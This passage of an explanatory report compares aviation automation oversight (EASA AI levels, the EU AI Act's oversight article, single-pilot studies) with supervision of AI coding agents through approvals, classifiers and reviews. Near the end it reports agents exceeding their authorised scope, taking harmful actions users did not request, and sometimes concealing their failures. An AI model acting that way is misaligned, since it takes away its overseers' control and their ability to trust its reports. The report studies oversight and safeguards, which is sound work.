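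The results may also depend on who was tested. Reactor crews work together, have written procedures, practise faults regularly and usually have minutes to recover from a mistake. Students in a laboratory have few of these advantages. But expertise is unlikely to explain everything, since *Impact of Automation* (Balfe et al.) tested expert operators with three realistic levels of automation and confirmed some of the laboratory findings.

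Drivers resemble the students more than the reactor crews. They are usually alone, with little or no training in takeovers and only seconds to act. It is therefore sensible to assume that the lumberjack effect applies to cars, especially Level 2 cars, which steer and brake automatically but require the driver to notice errors. It is still unclear whether the effect applies to control rooms. A fair test would give licensed crews a procedure system that occasionally recommends a wrong step and measure how long they take to notice at each level of automation.

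## Rules for AI in the cockpit and the control tower

The aircraft systems described so far follow rules that engineers wrote, even where the rules were bad. A machine-learning system adjusts itself to fit a large set of examples, and nobody writes down the rules it arrives at. EASA, the European Union's aviation regulator, has proposed requirements that would keep a person in charge of such systems. The requirements were still a proposal in September 2026. EASA is also exploring operations with nobody on board.

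### Why learned systems strain certification

To get ordinary aircraft software approved, a manufacturer has to show regulators, among other things, that every piece of code meets a requirement. The manufacturer derives these requirements from what the aircraft has to do, first for each system and then for each program. Tracing code to requirements helps engineers find functions that nobody intended, because the code for those functions matches no requirement.

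Tracing software back to its requirements doesn't work for a neural network that finds runways in camera images, because the network's behaviour depends on a very large number of values set by training, and no requirement explains any individual value. In a paper for a conference of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) points out that a model's behaviour cannot be separated from its data and learning process. If the training data had too few examples of wet runways at dusk, the network could therefore have a fault that nobody would find by reading the code.

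By 2022, manufacturers were asking to install neural networks. In *Trustworthiness of Machine Learning based Systems* (2022), EASA acknowledged that the certification rules for small aircraft did not adequately cover whether people could understand such a system, and required applicants to follow new guidance.

mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog post on EASA's latest guidance, explains that EASA uses the operational design domain as a "proxy" for traceability. This domain is a precise description of the conditions the AI is meant to handle. The developer cannot show which rule produced an output, but can show that the system was trained and tested for the conditions in which it produced that output.

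The data then have to cover the whole domain. According to *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-based Systems* (2026), EASA suggests dividing the conditions into small cells and checking the data in each. The number of cells grows quickly:

cells = (ranges per condition)^(number of conditions)

If a developer splits each condition, such as visibility or the height of the sun, into ten ranges, six conditions give a million combinations and ten give ten billion. At 1,000 simulated images a second, testing one image per combination would take about 17 minutes for six conditions and 116 days for ten, and each image would show little about other values within the same ranges.

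Testing alone is not a practical way to show that the most dangerous failures are rare enough. The usual limit for a failure that would destroy an airliner is one per billion flight hours. Demonstrating that with 95% confidence would take about three billion hours of testing without such a failure.

### What each level leaves to the human

EASA sorts AI by how much authority it has, much as earlier researchers sorted automation in general.

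| Level | What the AI does | What the human does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gathers and analyses information in the background | Makes every decision, with no direct contact with the AI |
| 1A | Adds to what the operator perceives | Makes every decision |
| 1B | Helps the operator choose | Makes every decision |
| 2A | Acts to achieve the operator's goal | Directs the AI and can override it at any moment |
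| 2B | Works with the operator on a shared goal and can take the initiative | Oversees the AI, can override it and remains mainly responsible |
| 3A | Decides and acts with full authority | Steps in from a distance when alerted |
| 3B | Decides and acts with full authority | Nothing during the operation |

*Human Factors Requirements for Human-AI Teaming in Aviation* (2025) describes prototypes of several such assistants. One directs a startled pilot to the instruments that matter, and another works with the crew to decide where to divert in bad weather. A third does routine tasks for a tower controller unless the controller vetoes them, an arrangement called management by exception.

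Which boundary matters most is debatable. mefby puts it between Levels 2 and 3, where the AI takes charge. *Human Factors Requirements for Human-AI Teaming in Aviation* puts it between 2A and 2B, because no civil cockpit today has a system that takes the initiative and negotiates with the crew. The boundary between 2A and 2B fits the evidence on mode confusion better. Autopilots surprise crews just by changing mode without a command, so an AI that starts tasks by itself could surprise them long before it has full authority.

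Most of these systems are still years away. In 2024, EASA was aiming for Level 2 around 2035 and did not expect autonomous airliners until after 2050. Stroeve, Kirwan and Everdij (2026) report in *Development of a Holistic Assessment Framework for the Design of AI-Based Automation* that no AI system with even a medium level of automation is yet used in live aviation operations.

### What the November 2025 proposal asks for

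EASA published its first proposed AI rules, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025, covering Levels 1 and 2. *How EASA is Building Trustworthy AI for Safer Skies*, a drone-industry article from 120mAGL, lists among the exclusions any system whose failure could be catastrophic and any that keeps learning in service. Updates would have to go through a controlled process on the ground. This would help operators as well as certifiers, because a pilot cannot rely on what they have learned about a system if its behaviour changes between flights.

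The provisions on human factors cover much the same ground as Billings's principles of 1991:

- **Override.** EASA told Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* that operators must understand the system's limitations and be able to "safely intervene when necessary". The word "safely" matters, since the 737 MAX crews could intervene against MCAS but had to keep doing so.
- **Explanation.** According to 120mAGL, the article on human-centred design requires "operational explainability". This means giving the operator the right amount of information at the right moment, because a full account of a neural network would be useless to a pilot in flight. The article also calls for shared awareness of the situation, flexible division of tasks and help in managing errors.
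- **Alerting.** EASA includes alerting, override and recovery in what it calls a "clear and workable human role", and warns that putting a human in the loop is not enough. It advises regulators to ask whether the expected role is realistic in abnormal operations. Boeing did not test that properly for MCAS, because its simulations left out the other alerts.
- **Training.** Waller, in *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*, lists deskilling and gaps in competence among the risks to assess, and includes an objective to adapt training to AI.

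These goals are sensible, but it is difficult to prove that a design meets them. For example, an explanation can make a wrong recommendation more convincing, so a developer should test whether pilots reject bad advice as well as whether they understand the explanation.

The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, objects to granting AI any operational authority in safety-critical work. It told Halldale that humans must remain the sole decision-makers and that "black box" systems are unsuitable. Applied strictly, this position would rule out Level 2. It would also be stricter than current practice for conventional automation, since Auto GCAS and angle-of-attack protection both act without the pilot's approval. The association's request that AI meet the same standards as any other aircraft system is easier to defend.

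Public comments closed in March 2026, and EASA had not published its responses by 10 September, according to *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026). A second proposal will adapt the general requirements to particular fields, such as airworthiness and air traffic control.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

EASA wrote the proposal in response to the EU's AI Act of 2024. Article 14 of the Act requires that people be able to oversee high-risk AI effectively while it is in use. The people assigned to this must be able to:

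1. understand the system's abilities and limits, and notice when it malfunctions;
2. stay aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name;
3. interpret the output correctly;
4. decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
5. interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

The last item is awkward for aviation because an aircraft cannot be shut down safely in flight. Someone or something else has to be ready to fly it.

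Article 14 applies to aircraft equipment only indirectly, through Article 108, which amends the EU's main aviation law so that future rules on AI safety components must take the Act's high-risk requirements into account. Stroeve and colleagues explain that the amendments cover airworthiness, air traffic management and drones. The wording "take into account" leaves EASA room to adapt the requirements, which it needs to do for the stop button to make sense in flight.

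Most duties for high-risk AI were originally due to apply in August 2026, with those for AI built into regulated products following a year later. An amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026 moved those dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, 2026). Neither date by itself makes Article 14 apply to airliners, because aviation's duties depend on when the EU adopts its new aviation rules.

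### Oversight when nobody is on board

In June 2026, EASA (2026) released a proposed third issue of its concept paper on AI and took comments until 12 August. The paper is guidance, not law. It adds Level 3 and covers operations in which the human is "either remotely present, or not present".

According to mefby, the paper proposes two ways to oversee Level 3 systems. Under remote oversight, a person intervenes only when the system raises an alert. Under delegated oversight, a separate automatic system monitors in place of a person. EASA intends both to satisfy Article 14.

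Remote oversight relieves people of constant monitoring, which they do badly. But it works only if the AI detects when it cannot handle a situation, and the person then has to understand that situation from a distance. The remote pilot would need enough time to take over. If the pilot did not respond, the aircraft would need a fallback, such as an automatic landing, just as some self-driving cars stop when the driver does not respond.

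Delegated oversight is harder to reconcile with Article 14, which requires oversight by people. Setting the operation's limits and reviewing its records gives people some control and arguably counts as oversight, but nobody could overrule a bad decision during the flight. Billings would not have called such a system human-centred, however safe it was. An independent overseer could still make it safer if it does not share the AI's sensors or blind spots.

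The concept paper also proposes letting an AI system with a demonstrated net safety benefit qualify for assurance requirements one level lower, though never for the most catastrophic failures. This is reasonable because people can die when a cautious rule delays a useful system. But it depends on good evidence of the benefit, and a manufacturer's list of accidents prevented, like the one for Auto GCAS, would not be enough.

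### The FAA avoids calling AI a teammate

The United States has taken a more general approach. In July 2024, the FAA published a roadmap for AI safety assurance that sets out principles and research plans but does not bind manufacturers. The agency aims to use existing regulation as far as possible and to introduce AI step by step, starting where the risks are low.

Like EASA, the FAA distinguishes learned AI, which stays fixed after training, from learning AI, which keeps changing in service. The two agencies differ more in how they describe the human role. EASA calls Level 2B human-AI teaming, whereas one of the FAA's principles is to "avoid personification". According to Airways, treating AI as a tool keeps accountability clear. Adams, in *Sorry Siri, Apologies Alexa, You Cannot Be a Virtual Co-Pilot*, quotes a similar passage, which says that AI may control specific flight functions but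 "is not accountable for anything". Its designer and maintainer are accountable, unless the law assigns responsibility to someone else.

The FAA's wording is better for deciding who is responsible for an accident, but EASA's is more useful for design because it focuses on whether the pilot and the machine each have information about what the other is doing. A regulator can ask for that coordination without treating the machine as a colleague.

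### Flying with one pilot at the controls

Reducing the crew tests how far regulators will let automation replace a person. EASA commissioned a consortium led by the Dutch research centre NLR to study two arrangements. In extended minimum-crew operations, two pilots handle the take-off and landing, and one rests during the cruise while the other flies alone. According to EASA, single-pilot operations have only one pilot in the cockpit from take-off to landing.

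The first arrangement is commercially attractive because it would let airlines send fewer pilots on long flights. These flights now carry three or four so that they can take turns resting, but only one would be needed in the cruise.

The researchers tested it in an Airbus A350 simulator in Munich in September 2024. According to EASA, they looked at workload, situation awareness and decision-making in normal flight and after failures. The study concluded that with current cockpits, an equivalent level of safety "cannot be sufficiently demonstrated", as quoted in AIN's *EASA Pauses Its Single-Pilot Operations Research* (2025). AFM's *European Regulator Rules Out Single-Pilot Airline Operations Amid Safety Concerns* (2025) lists the remaining risks: incapacitation, fatigue, drowsiness and the loss of cross-checking between pilots.

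EASA paused its work on rules for single-pilot flying in June 2025. AVweb's *EASA Pulls Back On Single-Pilot Ops* reports that cockpits would first need systems to manage workload, monitor the pilot's health and detect security threats.

Pilots' unions welcomed the result. Their international federation said that safety must not give way to "commercial convenience", but that this was "not a final verdict", according to Aviationline's *Single-pilot concept stalls on safety grounds for now*. AFM's *European Regulator Halts Single Pilot Certification Efforts Amid Safety and Technology Concerns* (2025) reports that Airbus was expected to continue its research. Unions have an interest in protecting jobs, and manufacturers have an interest in selling aircraft that are cheaper to fly.

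The study found that nobody could show flying with one pilot to be as safe as flying with two, which is weaker than showing it to be unsafe. That is enough to justify the pause, because those who want to remove a safeguard should have to prove that they can replace it. Air France 447 illustrates the risk in cruise, because the aircraft had already stalled when the resting captain returned. But that flight still had two pilots in the cockpit while he rested, so a second pilot does not guarantee safety.

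### Merlin's experimental flights

Merlin Labs, a US start-up, is developing a system that flies the aircraft and handles the radio. CNN's *AI is learning to fly airplanes* describes a 2026 test flight that its reporter joined over Rhode Island in a Cessna Caravan, a single-engined propeller aircraft. The system listened to a mock air traffic controller and replied in a computerised voice. When the test pilot said "Authorize", it turned the aircraft on to the new course. It later flew the approach in a slight crosswind and landed with the pilot's hands off the controls.

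The spoken authorisation is management by consent, and it gives the pilot a chance to catch a misheard instruction. That protection depends on the pilot also listening to the controller and not authorising turns out of habit.

Merlin's chief executive, Matthew George, argues that human error causes 80% of aviation accidents. He says the company wants to put AI alongside pilots, and that passenger flights without pilots are far off. Merlin reports hundreds of test flights and is seeking FAA certification. It has a contract worth more than $100 million to bring the system to the US Air Force's C-130 cargo aircraft. Jason Ambrosi, president of the Air Line Pilots Association, replied that automation should support pilots and that an airliner's most important safety feature is two well-trained, rested pilots.

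The 80% figure is weak support for replacing pilots because it counts their errors and leaves out the accidents they prevent. In a 2026 talk, the aerospace engineer Amy Pritchett said that technical malfunctions occur on roughly 20% of normal commercial flights (Aerospace America, 2026). Pilots usually handle them without trouble.

Suppose that ten million flights produce ten accidents, eight caused by pilot error and two by malfunctions that the crew could not handle. At Pritchett's rate, two million of those flights had a malfunction, so the pilots failed to handle one malfunction in a million. A machine that made none of the pilots' eight errors but mishandled one malfunction in 100,000 would have 20 accidents. The accident numbers are invented, but they show why Merlin needs evidence about malfunctions as well as smooth flights. Its argument is much stronger for a system that helps a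 pilot, because the pilot can still deal with what the machine cannot.

### Who answers for a delegated decision

Under US rule Part 91.3, the pilot in command is directly responsible for the aircraft and has final authority over it. Pritchett argues that automation separates responsibility from authority. A pilot can delegate authority to a machine and take it back, but stays legally responsible for the result, even when flying the aircraft remotely. The pilot may therefore have to answer for a machine's decision despite being unable to see how it was made and having too little time to correct it.

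She argues that most autonomous systems make this worse because they cannot detect when they have reached their limits and request help. Aerospace America reports that she wants them to announce what they are doing and explain their plans briefly, as a good co-pilot would. She would also give the machine dull jobs, such as routine radio calls and system checks, and leave pilots more of the flying, whereas Merlin's system takes over both the radio calls and the flying.

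Defenders of more automation can reply that captains already answer for things they have not done themselves, such as a landing flown by a co-pilot. This shows that delegation can be fair, but the captain knows how the co-pilot was trained, can ask about the plan and can see if the approach is going wrong. The comparison holds for an AI only if the pilot has similar information and enough time to act on it.

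Lawmakers could instead move some of the responsibility to the manufacturer or the airline. Stroeve and colleagues expect greater autonomy to have considerable legal consequences for how developers and users divide liability. Shifting responsibility would give developers a stronger reason to find faults before release, and would stop a pilot from taking the blame for a system nobody could supervise. But it would not help the crew during the flight, and investigators would need good records to establish whether the pilot or the machine had made a given decision.

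US guidance on TCAS offers a possible compromise. A crew that does not respond to a TCAS order is responsible for keeping clear of the other aircraft. The crew takes on that responsibility through a specific choice they can understand, although they have only seconds to make it. A similar rule could work for an AI with one narrow task, but less well for one that makes hundreds of connected decisions on a flight.

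The objection is therefore strongest at Levels 2B and 3A, where the human is still expected to step in but may not know enough to do so in time. At Level 3B there is no pilot to hold responsible, so the law has to assign responsibility to someone else. EASA tells regulators to ask applicants "who remains responsible for the decision or action in the case of advanced automation", but does not suggest an answer.

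## AI agents: which design patterns carry over

An AI agent is a program built around a language model that takes actions, such as editing files, running commands or sending messages. Software developers already use agents every day, while in aviation, EASA was aiming in 2024 for AI that acts on a pilot's behalf by around 2035. Several designs from cockpits and hospitals suit agents well, especially asking for approval only when an action is hard to undo. Others fit badly because they rely on a narrow task, predictable behaviour and a trained operator, which agents often lack.

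### What an agent does and how people supervise it

Suppose a developer asks an agent to fix a fault that makes an online shop charge some customers twice. The language model receives the request and a list of the tools it can use. It chooses a first step, such as searching the code for the payment function, and the software around it runs the search and returns the result. The model then chooses the next step. Repeating this loop, the agent might read ten files, make two edits and run tests before it tries to put the repaired code on the live site.

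The developer can supervise this work in three ways. They can approve each action, which is called management by consent. They can let the agent run and interrupt when something looks wrong, which is called management by exception. They can also leave the agent alone and review the result when it finishes, which is safe only if they can still undo any mistake.

Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers in the summer of 2025, 12 of whom worked at Microsoft, as the researchers did. The developers did much of their supervision before the agent started. They agreed a plan with it and split large jobs into small ones that they could check separately, and some listed things it must never delete. They rarely watched it work. Most never looked at its reasoning unprompted, and some relied on indirect signs of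 trouble, such as an unusually long run. One developer found that correcting an agent midway did not get it back on course, and that the only remedy was to stop it, rewrite the instructions and start again.

The safeguard developers discussed most was reviewing the finished code, which was hard because they had not written it. One struggled even to change a font size. When developers asked the agent to fix a mistake, it could also change other parts of the code, so they had to read everything again. Some took shortcuts, such as assuming that the agent had followed its plan or that code was correct if it passed its tests. Developers were also more careful when the stakes were higher. One read every line of code that would join a larger system, while another let the agent work unsupervised on prototypes that only had to work in a demonstration.

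The seventeen interviews fit Bainbridge's observation that people come to understand a process by acting on it, since the developers had to review work they had not done themselves. The interviews cannot show how many mistakes get past such reviews.

### How often people approve and interrupt

Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, originally asked for approval before each action unless the user changed the settings. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that newer users let the agent run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while people who had used it for 750 sessions did so in over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops. The typical turn took 45 seconds, though the longest 0.1% took more than 45 minutes.

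Anthropic concludes that experienced users move from approving each step to monitoring and stepping in when needed. That is plausible, but part of the change may follow from the settings, because users on automatic approval have to interrupt the agent to stop a bad step that they could otherwise refuse. Interruptions are also weak evidence about safety, since the most common reason, in 32% of cases, was to give the agent missing technical information or a correction, and another 17% came when the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much.

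Claude Code also stops on its own to ask questions, and it did so more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Pritchett wants something similar from cockpit automation, that it ask for help when it reaches its limits. Nobody has shown that Claude Code asks at the right moments, and Anthropic acknowledges that it may not.

By August 2026 Anthropic had decided that asking users to approve each action was not working. Its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of permission requests, and that a quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks bypassed. About half of active users had also written rules that let some commands run without asking, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything.

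People can approve 97% of requests without being careless, because most requests are probably safe, just as many of the drug alerts that clinicians override concern safe orders. Testing whether people notice the dangerous requests requires knowing which ones are dangerous.

### What happens when a request is dangerous

Anthropic ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, who worked on code in a test environment. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it only 13.6% of the time. They refused about 17% of the dangerous commands shown early in a session, but about 5% of those shown after 50 or more requests.

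The experiment probably overstates how careless developers are with their own work, because the testers had no files of their own to lose and were paid to finish a session. The fall from 17% to 5% may also be partly because the people who got through 50 requests were those who clicked fastest from the start. Still, the testers missed more than four in five clearly dangerous commands, so the safeguard would be poor even if real developers caught twice as many.

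Alternatively, an agent can ask for approval less often. Suppose it makes 300 requests a day, three of them harmful. A reviewer who sees only the 15 irreversible actions has more attention for each than one who sees all 300, but sees only two of the three harmful ones.

| | Asked about everything | Asked only about irreversible actions |
|---|---|---|
| Requests seen per day | 300 | 15 |
| Harmful requests among them | 3 | 2 |
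| Share of those caught | 30% | 80% |
| Harmful requests caught per day | 0.9 | 1.6 |

These numbers are invented to illustrate what the choice depends on. The selective reviewer does better if they catch more than 45% of the harmful requests among the 15, because 45% of two is 0.9. Harmful requests are also more common among those the selective reviewer sees (two in 15, compared with one in 100), so each request is more worth reading, as when a hospital checks only the kinds of orders that are often dangerous.

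Selective review also depends on sorting the actions correctly. If the 15 included only one of the harmful requests, the selective reviewer would catch 0.8 a day at the same 80% rate, fewer than the reviewer who sees everything. In either case, the third harmful request runs unreviewed, so somebody has to notice the damage later and reverse it.

The 80% figure is optimistic, because Anthropic's testers caught only 17% of dangerous commands even when they had seen few requests. If the selective reviewer caught 17% and the tired one 5%, they would stop 0.34 and 0.15 harmful requests a day, respectively. Asking less often would still be better, but most of the harm would get through. Requests therefore have to be easier to judge. For example, a request could state what the command will delete and that no copy exists, rather than leaving the user to work that out from a raw line of code.

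Some evidence suggests that people examine an agent's plans more closely than its individual requests. Claude Code users rejected 39% of the plans the agent showed them, compared with 3% of individual requests. A plan is easier to understand than a command, and it comes before the work starts. But a developer may reject a plan because it is clumsy, so the 39% does not measure how many dangerous plans people catch.

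Experienced users also seem to prefer fewer, more meaningful questions. *Hedwig* (2026), a paper on adjusting how much a coding agent does without asking, surveyed 21 of them. Eleven wanted the agent to check in at important milestones, and two wanted to hear from it only when something risky or unexpected happened. Their most common worry, mentioned by 13, was subtle faults that pass review, which check-ins at milestones will not necessarily catch.

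Checking everything can be unpleasant as well as ineffective. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, gave participants in four workshops 20 minutes to check an AI's marking of 82 exam answers, or about 15 seconds each. Many tried to check them all and found this frustrating. They were happier when they looked for the AI's typical mistakes or concentrated on borderline cases. The study did not compare how many errors each approach found.

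### Letting software check the agent

Anthropic responded by handing most of the checking to software. On 14 August 2026 it made "auto mode" the default for new Claude Code sessions on several plans. A separate classifier examines each action and blocks those that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's own systems. When an action is blocked, the agent looks for a safer method or asks the user. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking for approval.

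The classifier blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands in the experiment (89%), including 800 that the testers had approved. The testers stopped only six of the commands it missed, so adding their review to the classifier would have raised the total to 943. They caught about 5% of the classifier's misses, less than half their usual rate, so the commands that were hard for the software seem to have been hard for people too.

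This is a company's evidence for a change to its own product. Anthropic chose clearly dangerous commands, which may also be the easiest for a classifier to recognise. It still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems. That advice leads to a sensible division of work, in which software checks routine actions and people check a few important ones. An engineer in Anthropic's customer story *Running auto mode in production* works roughly this way. He keeps three or four agents running at once and looks in when he needs to, but reviews by hand any work that affects other teams.

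Auto mode resembles EASA's delegated oversight, except that the user can leave the mode at any time. But a developer supervising four agents at once has little idea what any of them is doing, so they will depend on the classifier to know when to step in.

### Whether developers will still be able to check code

People can review an agent's code only if they understand code, and beginners who learn with AI may understand less of it. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) tested this in a randomised experiment. According to InfoQ (2026), the participants were 52 mostly junior engineers who had used the programming language Python at least weekly for a year. They completed two tasks with a library none of them had used, Trio, which is for writing programs that do several things at once. Half had an AI assistant for the tasks, and everyone then took a quiz without it.

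Engineer's Codex, a newsletter, reports that the group with AI scored 4.15 points lower on a 27-point scale. A gap that large would arise by chance only about 1% of the time. The largest difference was on debugging questions, which test the skill a reviewer most needs. The AI group finished in a median of about 19.5 minutes and the others in 23, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

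Scores seemed to depend on how people used the assistant. Those who asked it to explain concepts scored 65% or more, while those who had it write the code scored below 40%. The experiment assigned people to have AI or not, but those with AI chose how to use it, so the ones who asked for explanations may simply have been keener to learn. The Decoder's *AI coding tools hurt learning unless you ask why, Anthropic study finds* gives another likely reason for the gap, which is that the group without AI ran into more errors, and working through them apparently helped those participants understand the library.

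The experiment concerns learning a new skill rather than losing an old one, so it does not add to the evidence from the colonoscopy study. It lasted at most about an hour and used a chat assistant, which leaves more of the work to the person than an agent does. It is mainly relevant to Bainbridge's fear that the next generation will have to supervise work they have never done by hand.

Organisations may also have little reason to prevent this. Gan and Gan set out the incentive in the economic model described earlier. An organisation checks work for errors using people and an automatic checker, and the evidence from each adds up:

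total evidence = baseline + human skill + automatic checker

An organisation catches more errors as its total evidence grows, but each extra unit helps less once it is catching nearly all of them. If two organisations each start with 0.48 units of human skill, adding one unit raises detection by about ten percentage points in the one with a weak checker, worth 2.25 units, but by only about 0.2 points in the one with an excellent checker, worth 16. Because practice costs money, the organisation with the excellent checker lets its human skill lapse.

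| Automatic checker | Human skill kept | Errors caught while it works | When it first fails | Ten periods later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 5.12 | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.8% |
| Medium | 2.46 | 91.1% | 50.0% | 74.6% |
| Excellent | 0.48 | 99.3% | 21.5% | 71.5% |

All these figures come from the model, not from measurements of a real organisation, so the useful result is the direction of the effect. The effect does not require complacency, because the organisation in the model foresees the loss of skill and bears the consequences of every error that gets through.

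Averaged over good and bad periods, the organisation with the excellent checker misses 8.8% of errors and the one with the weak checker misses 15.0%, so the model does not imply that organisations should use worse checkers. The reason to keep more skill is that errors during a failure might be especially harmful or common. Gan and Gan calculate that guaranteeing at least 50% detection during any failure would raise the excellent-checker organisation's costs by about 15%.

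Gan and Gan also calculate how much spare skill an organisation needs to cover the delay before retraining works. If it loses 10% of its skill each period and new training takes four periods to take effect, it must start with 1.372 times the skill it needs, because 1 ÷ 0.9³ = 1.372. A quicker remedy is to accept more false alarms. In the model, flagging 20% of sound work instead of 5% raises worst-case detection from 21.5% to 50.6%, but it also delays more sound work.

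In the model, the organisation knows that the checker has failed. A classifier that keeps running but misses new kinds of dangerous command would be worse, because nobody would flag more work or begin training. Gan and Gan suggest testing the checker regularly on fresh cases with known answers, and testing people on the same cases without the checker.

### Whether to rely on human oversight at all

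Supporters of applying human-centred design to AI hold that more automation need not mean less control. In his 2022 book *Human-Centered AI*, the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman argues that designers can provide high levels of both, and he recommends borrowing safety practices such as flight recorders and independent investigation. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, an essay on the website of Columbia University's Knight Institute, similarly argues that a developer can choose how much an agent does without asking, however capable the agent is.

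In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) apply Bainbridge's argument to AI agents. They think supervising agents wears away the attention and skill that supervision requires. They also describe a danger that Bainbridge did not face. Companies may train agents, unlike autopilots, on users' approvals, so if tired users approve whatever sounds confident, training could make the agents more confident and harder to check. The warning is reasonable, but they offer it as a possibility and have not shown it happening.

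Their remedies resemble those in the earlier cases. Users would record their own view before seeing the agent's, do some work without AI, and take turns supervising. Managers would plant known errors in the agent's output to see whether reviewers catch them, much as Anthropic did in its experiment. The person who approves the work would not gain from doing so. Most of these ideas come from research on other kinds of automation, and few have been tested with agents. Much of the evidence on developers comes from the interview study by Dhanorkar and colleagues, which Passi co-wrote.

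Mitchell and colleagues answer several objections. One is that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns a page to read, while an agent takes an action that the user has to authorise. Another is that better explanations will be enough. They reply that users seldom read explanations closely and may trust a wrong answer more because it comes with one. Both replies are sound, but neither shows that their own remedies would work better.

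*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) proposes judging oversight by whether it makes harm less likely or less severe, rather than by whether a person is in the loop. It also divides oversight among several people. A user may stop a single action, a developer may notice a pattern across thousands of actions and change the system, and a compliance officer may enforce the rules. Similarly, in aviation, pilots could counteract MCAS during a flight, but only Boeing could remove the fault from the whole fleet.

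Ben Green, who studies how governments use algorithms, reviewed 41 policies that require human oversight and argued in 2022 that people are generally unable to provide the oversight these policies require. He thinks such rules can make matters worse by making flawed systems seem safe. He proposes requiring agencies to justify using an algorithm and to produce evidence that people can oversee it.

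Anthropic's experiment supports Green's case against approving commands one at a time. It is weaker evidence against reviewing plans or limiting in advance what an agent can reach, because it tested neither. Green is still right to demand evidence for all of these methods, and planting errors is a practical way to get it.

In 2019 the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish described a "moral crumple zone", named after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. In her account, the human operator takes the blame for a failure they had little control over, which protects the reputation of the technology and its maker. Her examples include Air France 447 and Three Mile Island. Gaube and colleagues also worry that badly designed oversight gives people responsibility without the means to prevent harm.

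A developer who has approved 200 requests and misses the one that deletes a database is in a similar position. The company can point to the approval, although its own data show that such approvals catch few problems. The case for excusing the user is weaker if they understood the risk and turned off every check to save time. The fairest test of responsibility is whether the user had the information, the time and a realistic chance to say no.

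### Testing the comparison with aviation

The systems that pilots have willingly given authority to, such as TCAS and Auto GCAS, have narrow tasks. An agent's task can be almost anything the user asks for, and Mitchell and colleagues note that nobody can list in advance every sequence of actions an agent might take. Agents also exceeded their authorised scope in 2026, including in some sessions where Anthropic found harmful actions that users had not asked for. Comparisons with an autopilot do not cover this behaviour.

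Designers can still put firm boundaries around an open-ended task. An agent that has access only to a copy of the customer database cannot delete the original. A hard limit like this is easier to justify than one in a cockpit because it restricts only the agent. If the classifier in auto mode never allows a command, for example, users can leave the mode or run the command themselves.

Unstable behaviour is a larger problem. A pilot can learn what an autopilot does in each mode, though many pilots have gaps in their knowledge. One of the developers Dhanorkar interviewed said that an agent sometimes followed instructions and sometimes went off on a tangent. The product also changes while people are learning it, whereas EASA would allow updates to aviation AI only through a controlled process. A user's trust, built over hundreds of sessions, may therefore be based on an earlier version.

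The research on mode confusion carries over to AI agents. In Claude Code, pressing two keys changes the permission mode, which can determine whether the same command runs at once or waits for approval. Auto mode also suspends the user's broadest permission rules and restores them when the user switches to another mode. A display of the current mode is necessary, but the Asiana crew missed one that was correct. A message just before a risky command, stating that it will run without review, would be harder to miss.

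Airline pilots need a licence, training on the type of aircraft and regular tests, but anyone can direct an AI agent. Anthropic has studied about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, partly to find out whether people without formal coding experience can direct an agent through complex work. Asking an untrained user to approve a line of code is hardly a safeguard. Such users need stricter limits on what the agent can access, or someone qualified to review the result.

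An aircraft has to keep flying while its crew thinks, but most coding agents can safely wait overnight for an answer before they act. This makes management by consent much more practical than in a cockpit, and it makes the stop button in Article 14 easier to provide. Once a command starts, though, it may finish before anyone can read it, so designers should put the pause before a dangerous action rather than count on the user to interrupt. Interrupting can also do harm, since stopping an agent halfway through moving a company's data could leave the data in a worse state than letting it finish.

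Many of an agent's mistakes are also reversible. Developers normally keep earlier versions of their code, so they can restore a file that an agent has ruined. In February, Anthropic estimated that 0.8% of the actions agents took through its public interface were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. At that rate, a rule requiring approval for irreversible actions would interrupt the user about once in 125 actions. Anthropic's own model classified the actions one at a time, so the estimate could miss harm that builds up over several steps that each look easy to undo.

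Agents are furthest behind in accident reporting. Public investigators examined nearly all the crashes described earlier, and they could criticise the manufacturer, the airline and the regulator. Most of the figures on how people supervise agents come from Anthropic, which sells one. Anthropic says it has allowed three outside groups to analyse about 250,000 conversations, but it kept the right to review their work for privacy, confidential information and accuracy. Those studies examine ordinary use rather than accidents.

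Anthropic has also reported three dangerous actions that its classifier blocked inside the company. One was a set of commands that would have shut down training jobs running on hundreds of processors. Like the list of pilots saved by Auto GCAS, these cases show that the safeguard can work but not how often it fails. Agents have one advantage for investigators: the software that runs their commands can record every one. Investigators would need that raw record and not the agent's summary, because agents sometimes conceal their failures, according to evidence cited by Mitchell and colleagues.
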